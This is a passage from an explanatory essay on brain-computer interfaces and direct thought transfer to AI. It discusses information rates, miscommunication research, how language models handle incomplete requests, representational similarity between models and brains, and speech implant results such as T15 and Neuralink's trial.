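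The measurements don't quite prove this. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that they all come from behaviour produced with a natural body, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist, and its size "remains an empirical question". Even the measurement of the speedcuber's silent inspection counts only what the cuber later used. Twenty Questions is weaker evidence still, because it counts only the one thing the player settled on, not whatever else passed through their mind.

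But a faster inner stream might not help much. Jiang argues that a decoded state counts as something a person has said only when they select and confirm it. A word may be active in the brain because it is one of several candidates or because the person is trying not to say it. If the sender must will each message, as Musk requires, the link could run no faster than people can decide what to send.

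Language may also have adapted to this limit rather than caused it. In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, Futrell and Hahn (2025) simulated codes that reduce how much information the earlier part of a sequence carries about the later part. These codes divided messages into parts that work like words and phrases, and real languages also scored lower on this measure than artificial alternatives. If speakers shaped language to fit what a brain can process in sequence, the limit would remain even without words.

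Some people would still gain speed. The average volunteer in a large typing study typed 51 words a minute, only about 4 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method, although dictation would already provide most of the gain. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* found that people speaking a second language convey information much more slowly than native speakers do, though they presumably don't think more slowly about everything. People who can't speak because of paralysis have the most to gain, even from implants that are slower than ordinary speech.

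Speed also has little to do with whether a message is understood. At one bit per character, "tidy up" carries about seven bits. Specifying whether to archive or delete the drafts takes one more bit, which a person working at 10 bits per second could supply in a tenth of a second. The request was misunderstood because nobody realised which bit was missing. Jiang explains that such short requests usually work because the two sides already share a language, a history and a situation, so a few words only have to point to the right part of that shared background.

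### Faces and mental images

Scientists who doubt that implants would speed up conversation make an exception for pictures. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk wants more bandwidth between people and machines* (2023) gives the example of a mugging victim who can picture the attacker clearly but needs a long time to describe the face to a sketch artist. In theory, a device could send the image itself.

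Even when a witness describes an attacker's face, the main problem may be vocabulary rather than the amount of information. It takes only about 33 bits to single out one person among eight billion, so a witness could in principle identify an attacker in a few seconds. But that would require a code in which every bit halves the number of possible people, and English has no such code for faces. "Thin face, deep-set eyes" still fits an enormous number of people. A link that carried the image itself would avoid this gap in vocabulary, so it might be useful even at a modest speed.

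It is uncertain how much a direct exchange of thought would convey, because mental images may contain less than they seem to. Zheng and Meister point out that visual resolution drops steeply a few degrees from where people are looking, though they feel that they see the whole scene in sharp detail, and that guests who close their eyes at a dinner party can recall little of the table. A remembered face may be just as patchy. A witness trying to convey a face can also pick the closest of several sketches, which relies on recognition and needs hardly any description.

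### How often people stop to repair a misunderstanding

When people miss part of what someone says in conversation, they ask for it. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues searched recordings of informal conversation in 12 languages for moments when someone signalled trouble with what another person had just said. They found about 2,000, or one every 1.4 minutes on average. Some people said only "Huh?", others asked about a particular part ("Who?"), and others offered an interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("You mean the blue one?"). Listeners tended to use the most specific form they could, which spared the speaker from repeating everything.

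This rate is high, but it counts successes as much as failures, because each request gave the speaker a chance to fix the problem, usually within seconds. It also combines different causes. Some listeners missed a word because of noise, which is channel loss, while others heard every word but couldn't tell who "she" referred to. The rate therefore doesn't measure the share of misunderstandings that come from compression, which Musk's argument depends on. It does show how much people rely on being able to interrupt, which they couldn't do over a one-way link.

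### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

Repair works only if someone realises that something has gone wrong, and speakers are poor judges of this. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, gave people ambiguous sentences such as "Angela killed the man with the gun". The speaker knew which meaning to convey, said the sentence to a listener and then guessed which meaning the listener had understood. Speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%. They missed 46% of the misunderstandings, but wrongly suspected one in only 12% of the cases where the listener had understood.

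This probably happens because speakers who know what they mean hear that meaning in the sentence. Of all these experiments, this one gives Musk the most support, because the speaker has a definite meaning in mind, the words don't fully convey it, and the speaker can't tell what is missing. A device that sent the speaker's picture of Angela holding the gun would have prevented the error. But Keysar and Henly chose the sentences for their ambiguity and didn't let listeners ask questions. Speakers who could choose their own words might have said "Angela used the gun to kill the man", if they had realized they needed to.

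A different kind of error arises when both people are sure of a word but mean different things by it. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked people to compare animals and judge which features each animal had. They did the same for well-known politicians. They then used a statistical method to group people whose answers followed the same pattern, and estimated that at least 10 to 30 measurably different versions of a concept exist in the population, even for common nouns. Participants generally overestimated how many others would agree with them.

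The number of versions of a concept depends partly on how finely the method divides people. Two people who disagree about whether penguins are heavy will still point to the same bird. Such differences seldom matter for a word like "penguin", but they matter more for "tidy", "urgent" or "fair", where people act on the details. A link would fix this concept mismatch only by conveying how one person's concept differs from the other's, perhaps by sending one person's mental picture of a tidy folder.

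### People who don't know their own reasons

Musk also assumes that the sender has a definite thought to send. Psychologists have doubted this since the 1970s, at least when the thought is about why someone did something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described a stall where shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality. When the experimenters asked whether the position could have affected them, almost all said no.

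Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that they explain their judgements with theories about plausible causes. Critics thought this went too far. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that the experimenters could see the effect of the stockings' position only by comparing many shoppers, which no single shopper could do. Newell and Shanks (2014) suggested that shoppers went through the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the others. Position would then have influenced them only indirectly, and they would have been right to deny that they chose a pair because it was on the right. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report quite accurately what they are attending to while they solve a problem, but that their reports become less accurate when someone asks for reasons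 afterwards.

Choice-blindness experiments make the problem harder to dismiss because the experimenters know that a participant's explanation is wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to give participants the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, sometimes mentioning earrings that only that face had.

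Participants may not have cared much which stranger was prettier, or may have been too polite to tell the experimenter about a mistake. A later study makes indifference a less likely explanation. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed some of people's answers to a questionnaire on moral issues, and 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements. Many of them then argued for the opposite of what they had first marked.

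Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had made the decision. With this help, participants detected the switch in 80% of cases. So people seem to have some of the self-knowledge they appear to lack, but don't normally retrieve it.

A device that recorded someone's brain during a choice might capture influences that the person would later leave out or misreport. Faster speech could not do this. But the device might also record a preference that was weak or still changing, and an AI that treated it as settled would unintentionally do what the experimenters did on purpose, which was to attribute to people a choice they had not made. The interviews suggest that careful questioning, which requires no surgery, is sometimes enough.

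### What AI models do with incomplete requests

People often give AI models incomplete requests. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when the details arrive gradually. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or solving a maths problem, into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the complete instruction at once.

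As a check, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces in a single message, and performance stayed at about 95% of the original level. Very little information had gone missing, so the loss came from spreading it across several messages. Models tended to attempt a full answer early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep those assumptions when later messages contradicted them. The main effect was on reliability. A model's best attempts got only moderately worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled.

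This is a failure to cope with missing context and has little to do with compression. The AI would have damaged the folder in the same way if the person had typed "tidy up" and then mentioned Monday's deadline after the AI had committed to deleting the drafts.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared logs of people talking to AI models with logs of people helping other people. The models were three times less likely than the human helpers to start a clarification, and 16 times less likely to make a follow-up request. Conversations with early problems of this kind were also more likely to break down later.

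Asking helps only if the model asks about the right thing. *QuestBench* (2025), by Li, Kim and Wang, consists of problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact, and the model must choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often failed to choose the right question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem.

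Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from real software problems and let coding agents question a simulated user who had the full description. The agents had trouble telling complete requests from incomplete ones. When they did ask, they performed up to 74% better than when they didn't. These tests all used models from 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced, so the exact numbers are probably out of date.

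A model that asked good questions could also bring up things the person wasn't thinking of, which a brain link would miss. But the simulated users in these tests were unusually easy to question because each had a complete instruction to consult. Someone who has just asked an AI to tidy a folder may have to look through the drafts before they can answer its questions.

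## Comparisons of how brains and AI models represent the same things

If brains have no common format, as Lupyan and Clark argued, a direct exchange of thought needs a mapping from one system's representations to the other's. How well that mapping could work depends on how similarly the two systems represent the same things. Researchers have measured this similarity between AI models, between people, and between people and language models.

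### A mapping in two dimensions

Two hypothetical AI assistants, A and B, both represent each instruction about the drafts as two numbers. B's arrangement of the instructions is the same as A's, but rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise.

| Instruction | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Archive | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Archive now, delete in a month | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Suppose A represents archiving the drafts as (0, 1) and sends this state to B as an instruction. The state arrives without error, but B represents deleting the drafts as (0, 1), so it deletes them. This error is a format mismatch, and a faster channel would not prevent it.

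Engineers who know how both assistants represent "delete" and "archive" can fit a mapping. They need a matrix M that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 0), and there is only one:

M = [0 −1; 1 0], which turns (x, y) into (−y, x)

The engineers didn't use the third instruction to find M, but M converts it correctly, from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). M works on new cases because B's arrangement is a rotation of A's. If B had bent or stretched the space unevenly, M might have converted the third instruction incorrectly. Larger spaces need more examples. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, engineers would need at least 4,096 known pairs to determine M, unless they restricted its form.

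Now suppose B has no horizontal dimension because it never learned about archives. It represents every instruction only by the vertical number, which measures deletion. "Archive now, delete in a month" becomes 1, the same number B uses for "delete". The engineers could choose another matrix that maps the instruction to a different point on B's line, but every point on that line represents some amount of deletion. This is a concept mismatch, and B would have to learn a new concept before any mapping could help.

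### Whether AI models are converging

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text would be two kinds of shadow, and good models would infer the same reality from either. One of several reasons the paper gives is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so models that can do many tasks have fewer ways to differ.

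They tested the idea on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model represented the pictures, and a language model represented the captions. For each picture *i*, they found the ten pictures closest to it in the vision model, N_V(i), and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, N_L(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

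s = average over i of |N_V(i) ∩ N_L(i)| / 10

Identical neighbours would give a score of 1, and two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, as the hypothesis implies. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means the two models shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference. They also accepted that models can't form the same representation if their inputs contain different information, and asked how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

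Researchers use several such measures, and each can miss something that matters for direct exchange.

| Measure | What it compares | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items lie closest to each item | Different distances to those neighbours, and disagreement about details if the set of items is small |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | The distances between all pairs of items, as Laakso and Cottrell did | Which item is which, if the arrangement is symmetrical |
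| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Mainly the few directions in which the items vary most | Disagreement about finer distinctions |

Rotation doesn't affect any of these measures. Assistants A and B would therefore get a perfect RSA score, although B misreads everything A sends. A high score is a reason to think engineers could find a mapping between two systems, but it doesn't mean the systems can already understand each other.

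Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA scores are higher for models with longer lists of numbers, even when the data are random. Deeper models also tend to score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. More capable models seem to be more similar in which things they represent as alike,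 but not in how far apart they represent them.

A more damaging criticism is that the test was too small. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues pointed out in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that in a set of 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a larger set, a vision model might match a picture of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one that names the same make. When they increased the set from 1,024 to 15 million items, the score for a vision model paired with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in sets of a million or more.

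*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger set, which makes the test stricter. Koepke and colleagues would agree that the test becomes stricter, and they found a stable score when they counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. But scale alone can't explain why two models of the same kind did so much better on the same strict test. The most likely explanation is that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so the gap wasn't simply due to details missing from the captions.

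The newest test supports the hypothesis more strongly. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that Wikipedia's short, messy captions had lowered the scores. On careful descriptions written by people, vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues had found that the link between scores and ability levelled off in recent language models. On these descriptions, the link was clear again for general and scientific knowledge, but absent for mathematics. However, Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pictures at a time, so their result doesn't answer the objection about detail.

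Detail matters because Musk promised precision. A mapping that reliably conveyed "car", but not which car or the angle it was seen from, would be less precise than a short sentence.

### Translating without matched examples

Fitting M took two instructions whose representations in both assistants were known. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, managed without any matched examples. Their method, vec2vec, translates between models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers, called an embedding, which search engines use to find similar texts. It receives a large pile of embeddings from each model, made from different texts, and learns to convert one kind into the other by way of a shared intermediate space. Training rewards it for meeting several conditions at once:

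- A second network, trained to spot fakes, can't distinguish the translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back ends up where it started.
- Texts that were close together before translation are still close together afterwards.

Jha and colleagues then tested the method on new texts. When the two models were built on different base networks, the translated embedding was closest to the correct text out of 8,192 between 82% and 100% of the time. Without translation, the match rate was about zero. The method did much worse on texts less like its training material, which was search questions and Wikipedia answers. On patient records, the match rate for the same kinds of model pairs was between 1% and 60%. With CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, it ranged from 0 to 72%.

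vec2vec suggests that engineers might record a great many thoughts from both Alice and Bob and match the two collections by their overall shape, without asking either person what they were thinking, which had seemed necessary for collecting examples from two people.

The amount of data is a serious obstacle, though. With a million embeddings from one model and 50,000 from the other, vec2vec matched 81% of texts, but it matched only 1% when the 50,000 was cut to 10,000. At five seconds per recording, 50,000 thoughts would take Alice about 69 hours, and a million would take Bob nearly 1,400. Brain recordings are also noisy, whereas a model gives the same embedding for the same text every time. Both sets of embeddings also came from the same kind of text, so Alice and Bob would probably have to think about roughly the same things in roughly the same proportions, which is hard to arrange for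 wishes and worries.

### Matching one brain to another

In 2011, long before vec2vec, James Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment, a method for fitting mappings between different people's brain activity. It is unrelated to AI alignment. Participants watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes of tissue a few millimetres wide, so each moment of the film yields a list of numbers for a brain region, one per voxel.

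Two people's lists don't match voxel by voxel, even after researchers have lined up the anatomy of their brains. Hyperalignment treats the difference as a rotation, as in the example of A and B. If X₁ and X₂ hold two people's lists, with one row for each moment, the method finds the rotation (or reflection) R that brings the second set closest to the first:

minimise ‖X₁ − X₂R‖², where RᵀR = I

It then averages the two sets, rotates a third person's data to fit the average, and continues until everyone's data maps into one common space. Haxby and colleagues found that 35 dimensions were enough for the part of the brain they studied, which helps people recognise objects. In that space, a program trained on other people's brain activity could identify what someone was looking at about as well as one trained on that person's own activity.

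This is good evidence against the view that each brain's format is entirely private. But the method requires everyone to see the same film at the same pace, and the researchers tested it on things people were looking at. That leaves open whether the same rotation would convert a memory or an intention, and a film offers few examples of either.

Zada and colleagues applied a related idea to conversation in 2024. They recorded five pairs of epilepsy patients, who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons, while each pair talked face to face. The researchers related activity in both brains to a language model's hidden states for each word, rather than mapping one brain directly onto the other. Brain activity that fitted a word's hidden state appeared in the speaker before the word was spoken and in the listener shortly afterwards. The hidden states also captured the link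 between the two brains better than models of grammar or pronunciation did.

So a language model's space can serve as a common format for relating two brains. That doesn't mean anything other than words passed between them, since the researchers computed the hidden states from a transcript, which would lack anything the speaker thought but didn't say. The study is therefore more useful for understanding how speech coordinates two brains than for identifying what speech fails to convey.

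### Predicting brain activity from a language model

Most comparisons between people and language models use an encoding model, which predicts a person's brain activity from a language model's hidden states. Researchers usually build one like this:

1. A person reads or hears a text while a scanner records their brain activity.
2. The researchers feed the same text to a language model and save the hidden states from one of its layers.
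3. For each voxel, they find weights w that best predict its activity y from the hidden states X, with a penalty α that discourages large weights: minimise ‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖².
4. They use these weights to predict the activity for text they had set aside, and correlate the prediction with the recording.

Even a perfect model of the brain couldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings contain noise. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score possible with the data, for example by checking how well one person's recordings predict another's. If the ceiling is 0.5, a model with a correlation of 0.4 has reached 80% of the highest possible score.

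In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable brain activity in people reading sentences. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and found a simpler explanation for much of this result. The 2021 study had shuffled the recordings before setting some aside for testing. Brain activity changes slowly, so a test recording often resembled a training recording made seconds earlier, and a trivial model based only on which recordings were close in time did better than the language models. Even without that flaw, sentence length, sentence position and the ordinary meanings of the words accounted for most of what the language models could predict. A high score can therefore mean that the brain and the model both track something simple, such as sentence length.

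*Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 language models with fMRI recordings of Mandarin speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. In most cases, a model's middle layers predicted brain activity better than its last layer, so the match seems to be strongest somewhat before the model selects its next word. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to exchange something other than words. Lei and colleagues also found that better models matched the brain more closely, but their test of quality was poor. Models had to pick the correct translation of a sentence from five options, and the best model was right only 31% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.

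Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked for concepts that don't depend on language. They used brain recordings of 17 people thinking about 180 concepts, such as "bird", each presented in a sentence, in a cloud of related words, and with a picture. The researchers found the parts of the brain that responded to a concept in a similar way all three times. All 15 models tested predicted activity in these parts, and predictions were better where the response was more consistent, including in places that respond only weakly to language. However, the concept's name also appeared next to the picture, so some of the consistency could come from participants reading the same word each time.

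### Differences between people and between tasks

A mapping that works on average across many people may not work for one person. Karas, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing*, used recordings of 23 students who typed short computer programs and opinion pieces in a scanner. At each moment, the researchers gave a language model what the student had typed so far and used its hidden states to predict the student's brain activity. The brain areas where this worked best overlapped by 66% across layers of the model for the same student, but by only 39% between students. An engineer who had calibrated a link on one person therefore couldn't expect it to work on another without recording that person too.

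Karas and colleagues also report that language models predict brain activity better when people write code than when they write prose. With one of the better models, the average scores were 0.58 for code and 0.49 for prose, on a scale that stretches high correlations slightly. They attribute the difference to the strict structure of code. But their strongest statistical result comes from comparing different settings of the analysis, which all use the same 23 students. When they compared the students, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060).

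The scores are also inflated, because they cover only the 10,000 voxels, out of about 131,000, whose predictions turned out best. With roughly 68 test scans per task, noise alone would give the best 10,000 voxels an average score of about 0.23 if the scans were independent. The scans were less than a second apart and would have resembled one another, so the average from noise is probably higher.

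In *Path to Intelligence*, Ngo, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a task without language, in which patients with electrodes in their brains pressed a button when a target changed colour. A language model received each trial as a list of numbered time steps. The mapping from the model's hidden states to brain activity had one part shared by all patients and another that the researchers had to fit to each patient, because the electrodes were in different places. The mapping predicted the recordings fairly well. However, the model could tell from the numbering how far each trial had progressed, so the mapping could have learned how brain activity usually rises and falls during a trial without any deeper similarity between the model and the brain.

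### Similar arrangements and different uses

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that brains and AI models represent things similarly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including with the human brain, "already overwhelming". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the similarity may be spurious correlation and suggests examining how systems use their representations in a task.

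The second position matters more for misunderstanding. Suppose engineers have fitted M correctly, and B represents "archive" in exactly the right place relative to "delete" and everything else. B may still treat an archive as a place for files that it can erase when the disk is full. A and B would then score perfectly on every measure of similarity for these instructions, but B would still erase the drafts. Similar arrangements show that a mapping is possible for the things the researchers tested, but not that both systems would draw the same conclusions or act in the same way.

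Model stitching is a better test. Researchers connect the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a simple fitted mapping, then check whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues describe earlier work in which a single linear mapping from a vision model to a language model let the language model caption pictures and answer questions about them. The language model had to use the vision model's output, so the test would have exposed at least some differences in how the two models use their representations. Experiments in which one language model continues from another's converted KV cache test this further. An encoding model can't test this in people, because it predicts brain activity without putting anything into the brain.

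## Experiments that read a person's thoughts into a machine

An encoding model predicts brain activity from words. A link from a person to an AI would need a decoder, which does the reverse. A few people who can no longer speak clearly have implants whose decoders turn their attempts to speak into text or a synthetic voice. The person has already chosen the words before the decoder starts working. Researchers have also tried to decode words that people only think, and the content of what they see or hear, but those results are less accurate.

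### From voltages to a sentence

The best-documented speech implant belongs to a man in his forties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. His code name in the trial is T15. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control*, describe how his system works:

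1. **Recording.** Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. The system measures the voltage at each one 30,000 times a second.
2. **Feature extraction.** Every 20 milliseconds, software computes two numbers per electrode. One counts how often the voltage crossed a threshold, a sign that a nearby neuron fired, and the other measures the strength of the signal at the frequencies that firing produces.
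3. **Decoder.** Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns these numbers into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English, for silence and for a blank.
4. **Language model.** A program that knows which words tend to follow which looks for the likeliest sentence, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. When T15 stops, a large language model rescores the best candidates, and the final sentence typically appears after just under two seconds.

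T15 can correct the sentence by looking at buttons on the screen, and a synthetic voice resembling his own from before the illness can read it aloud. The decoder learned from sentences that T15 tried to say while reading them off a screen and from everyday sentences that he had marked as correct. In both cases, the researchers knew which words he intended.

### Raw data and content

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, according to Business Today. If it samples each of them 20,000 times a second and stores each sample in 10 bits, the electrodes produce about 205 million bits per second (1,024 × 20,000 × 10). It is tempting to take this as the size of the thought behind the words, but most of it disappears on the way to the screen for good reasons. In T15's system, the amounts fall like this:

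| Stage | Calculation | Amount per second |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage samples | 256 × 30,000 | 7.7 million numbers |
| Features | 512 × 50 | 25,600 numbers |
| Sound probabilities | 41 × 12.5 | About 510 numbers |
| Words in daily use | 56 a minute | 0.9 words |

Fifty-six words a minute is about 5 bits per second at Zheng and Meister's figure of one bit per character. The samples reduce to so few bits partly because the system measures each neuron's pulse, which lasts about a millisecond, some 30 times. They also include electrical noise and the activity of neurons unrelated to the sentence. Similarly, a CD-quality recording of someone saying "yes" takes up about 700,000 bits, although the answer conveys at most one bit.

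The system discards some information that matters to a listener, such as which words the speaker stresses. In *Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus*, T15 tried to say some words in a sentence louder than others. A second decoder classified the loudness correctly 94% of the time and put the loud words in capitals, while the word error rate stayed at about 3%. Someone using such a device could stress a word in an instruction to an AI, as in "delete the OLD drafts." This would reduce channel loss compared with plain text, but people who can speak already have this benefit.

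More electrodes would probably make decoding more accurate, but a device that decodes attempts to speak can't produce words faster than T15 tries to say them.

### Speech implants and Neuralink's claim

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the decoder added, dropped or got wrong, divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. In the table below, the results up to 2024 come from the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026). The figures for 2026 come from Card and colleagues, except the last, which Neuralink announced and El Español reported in *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma*.

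| Year | Participant and task | Words per minute | Vocabulary | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Man with a brain-stem stroke | 15 | 50 | 25.6% |
| 2023 | Woman with ALS | 62 | 125,000 | 23.8% |
| 2023 | Woman with severe paralysis | 78 | 1,024 | 25.5% |
| 2024 | T15, copying sentences | 32 | 125,000 | 2.5% |
| 2026 | T15, copying sentences aloud | 31 | 125,000 | Under 1% |
| 2026 | T15, copying sentences by mouthing them | 50 | 125,000 | 3.5% |
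| 2026 | Neuralink participant, task not stated | 75 | 125,000 | 5.8% |

Other work has reduced the delay. A 2025 implant produced a synthetic voice at 47.5 words a minute, starting about a second after the participant began trying to speak, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). The shorter delay makes interruptions easier, which listeners rely on to repair misunderstandings.

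Card and colleagues report a best accuracy of 99.2%, which T15 reached while copying sentences. Everyday use is a harder test. Over nearly two years, he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, kept a full-time job and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Before that, he communicated at 6.8 words a minute through people trained to understand him, and at 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse.

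T15 rated each sentence himself. He marked 53% as correct straight away, corrected another 13%, and accepted 26% as "mostly correct", which to him meant that about two thirds of the words were right. He rated the rest as incorrect. Nobody can calculate a word error rate for these conversations, because only T15 knows what he was trying to say.

Neuralink's figures come from its VOICE trial, which began in October 2025 and doesn't have to report results until October 2029, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*. The company plans to enrol about six people. The trial's primary outcome is harm from the device or the surgery in the first year, and speech is a secondary outcome. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes that the 75 words a minute came from one participant, in the first week of use, and that Neuralink has published no peer-reviewed paper. The company also hasn't said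 what the participant was doing, which matters because copied sentences are easier to decode than free conversation. If the task was copying, Neuralink's participant was 50% faster than T15 was when he mouthed the words, but with more errors. T15's results show that people can trade accuracy for speed.

Musk went further in a post on 30 October 2026, two days after the announcement, saying that the output of Neuralink's device will "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", according to NDTV Profit. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute and typing on a phone at 36, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The claimed result is therefore faster than typing on a phone but less than half the speed of conversation. Even the company's target of 140 words a minute, reported in РБК-Україна's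 *Прорив від Neuralink*, is slower than ordinary conversation.

Neuralink may hope to pass that limit by having people imagine speaking instead of attempting to speak. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how the company trained the decoder for one participant. He first said sentences aloud, then mouthed them, and finally only imagined them. Imagined speech needs no breath or muscles, so it could well be faster for someone who is paralysed. But the person still has to produce one word after another, and if Zheng and Meister are right about the speed of conscious thought, imagined speech would not be vastly faster than talking.

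In the same week, Neuralink's engineers showed a participant starting an AI agent based on Musk's Grok model by thinking "Hey Neuralink". This is already a link from a person to an AI, but it carries only words, so an instruction like "tidy up" would be as ambiguous as if the participant had typed it.

### Words that people think but don't try to say

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied inner speech, the words people say to themselves without moving. Their four participants, including T15, had electrodes in the brain areas that control speech. A word produced a similar pattern of activity there whether a participant tried to say it or only thought it, though the pattern was weaker when it was only thought. Overall activity also differed between the two conditions, and a decoder can use this difference, which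 the researchers call a "motor-intent" signal, to tell them apart.

Three of the participants then thought whole sentences that the researchers had given them, while a decoder turned the thoughts into text in real time. The word error rate was between 14% and 33% with a vocabulary of 50 words, and between 26% and 54% with 125,000 words. All three preferred thinking the sentences to trying to speak them because it took less effort, but a sentence in which every third or fourth word is wrong would cause many new misunderstandings.

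The researchers also tested whether an implant could pick up words that nobody had asked the participants to think. One participant memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, the researchers could partly decode the arrows from a speech area of her brain. They could not do so when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she had to copy a drawing that required the same movements. The most likely explanation is that she was repeating the directions to herself. In another test, two participants silently counted shapes on a screen, and the decoder's numbers rose as they counted.

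Free thought was much harder to decode. When participants were asked to think about a favourite film quote, for example, the decoder produced more words than when they were asked to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish it because they couldn't tell whether it represented what the participants had thought. They add that many people's private thinking may not consist of sentences at all. A word decoder could not detect a thought made only of images.

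### Decoding without surgery

Implants require brain surgery, so few healthy people are likely to want one. Researchers at Meta have decoded sentences as 35 volunteers typed them, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgically implanted chips*, reports that the system got 29% of characters wrong on average. Frontier's *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (2026) adds that the error rate ranged from 18% for the best volunteer to 47% for the worst, and that it rose to 65% with electrodes on the scalp instead of MEG.

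In 2023, Tang and colleagues tried to decode meaning instead of movement. Their volunteers each listened to podcasts in an fMRI scanner for 16 hours, which provided enough data to build an encoding model of each person's brain. The decoder used a language model to generate possible continuations of the text, used the encoding model to predict the brain activity each would cause, and kept those whose predictions came closest to the recording.

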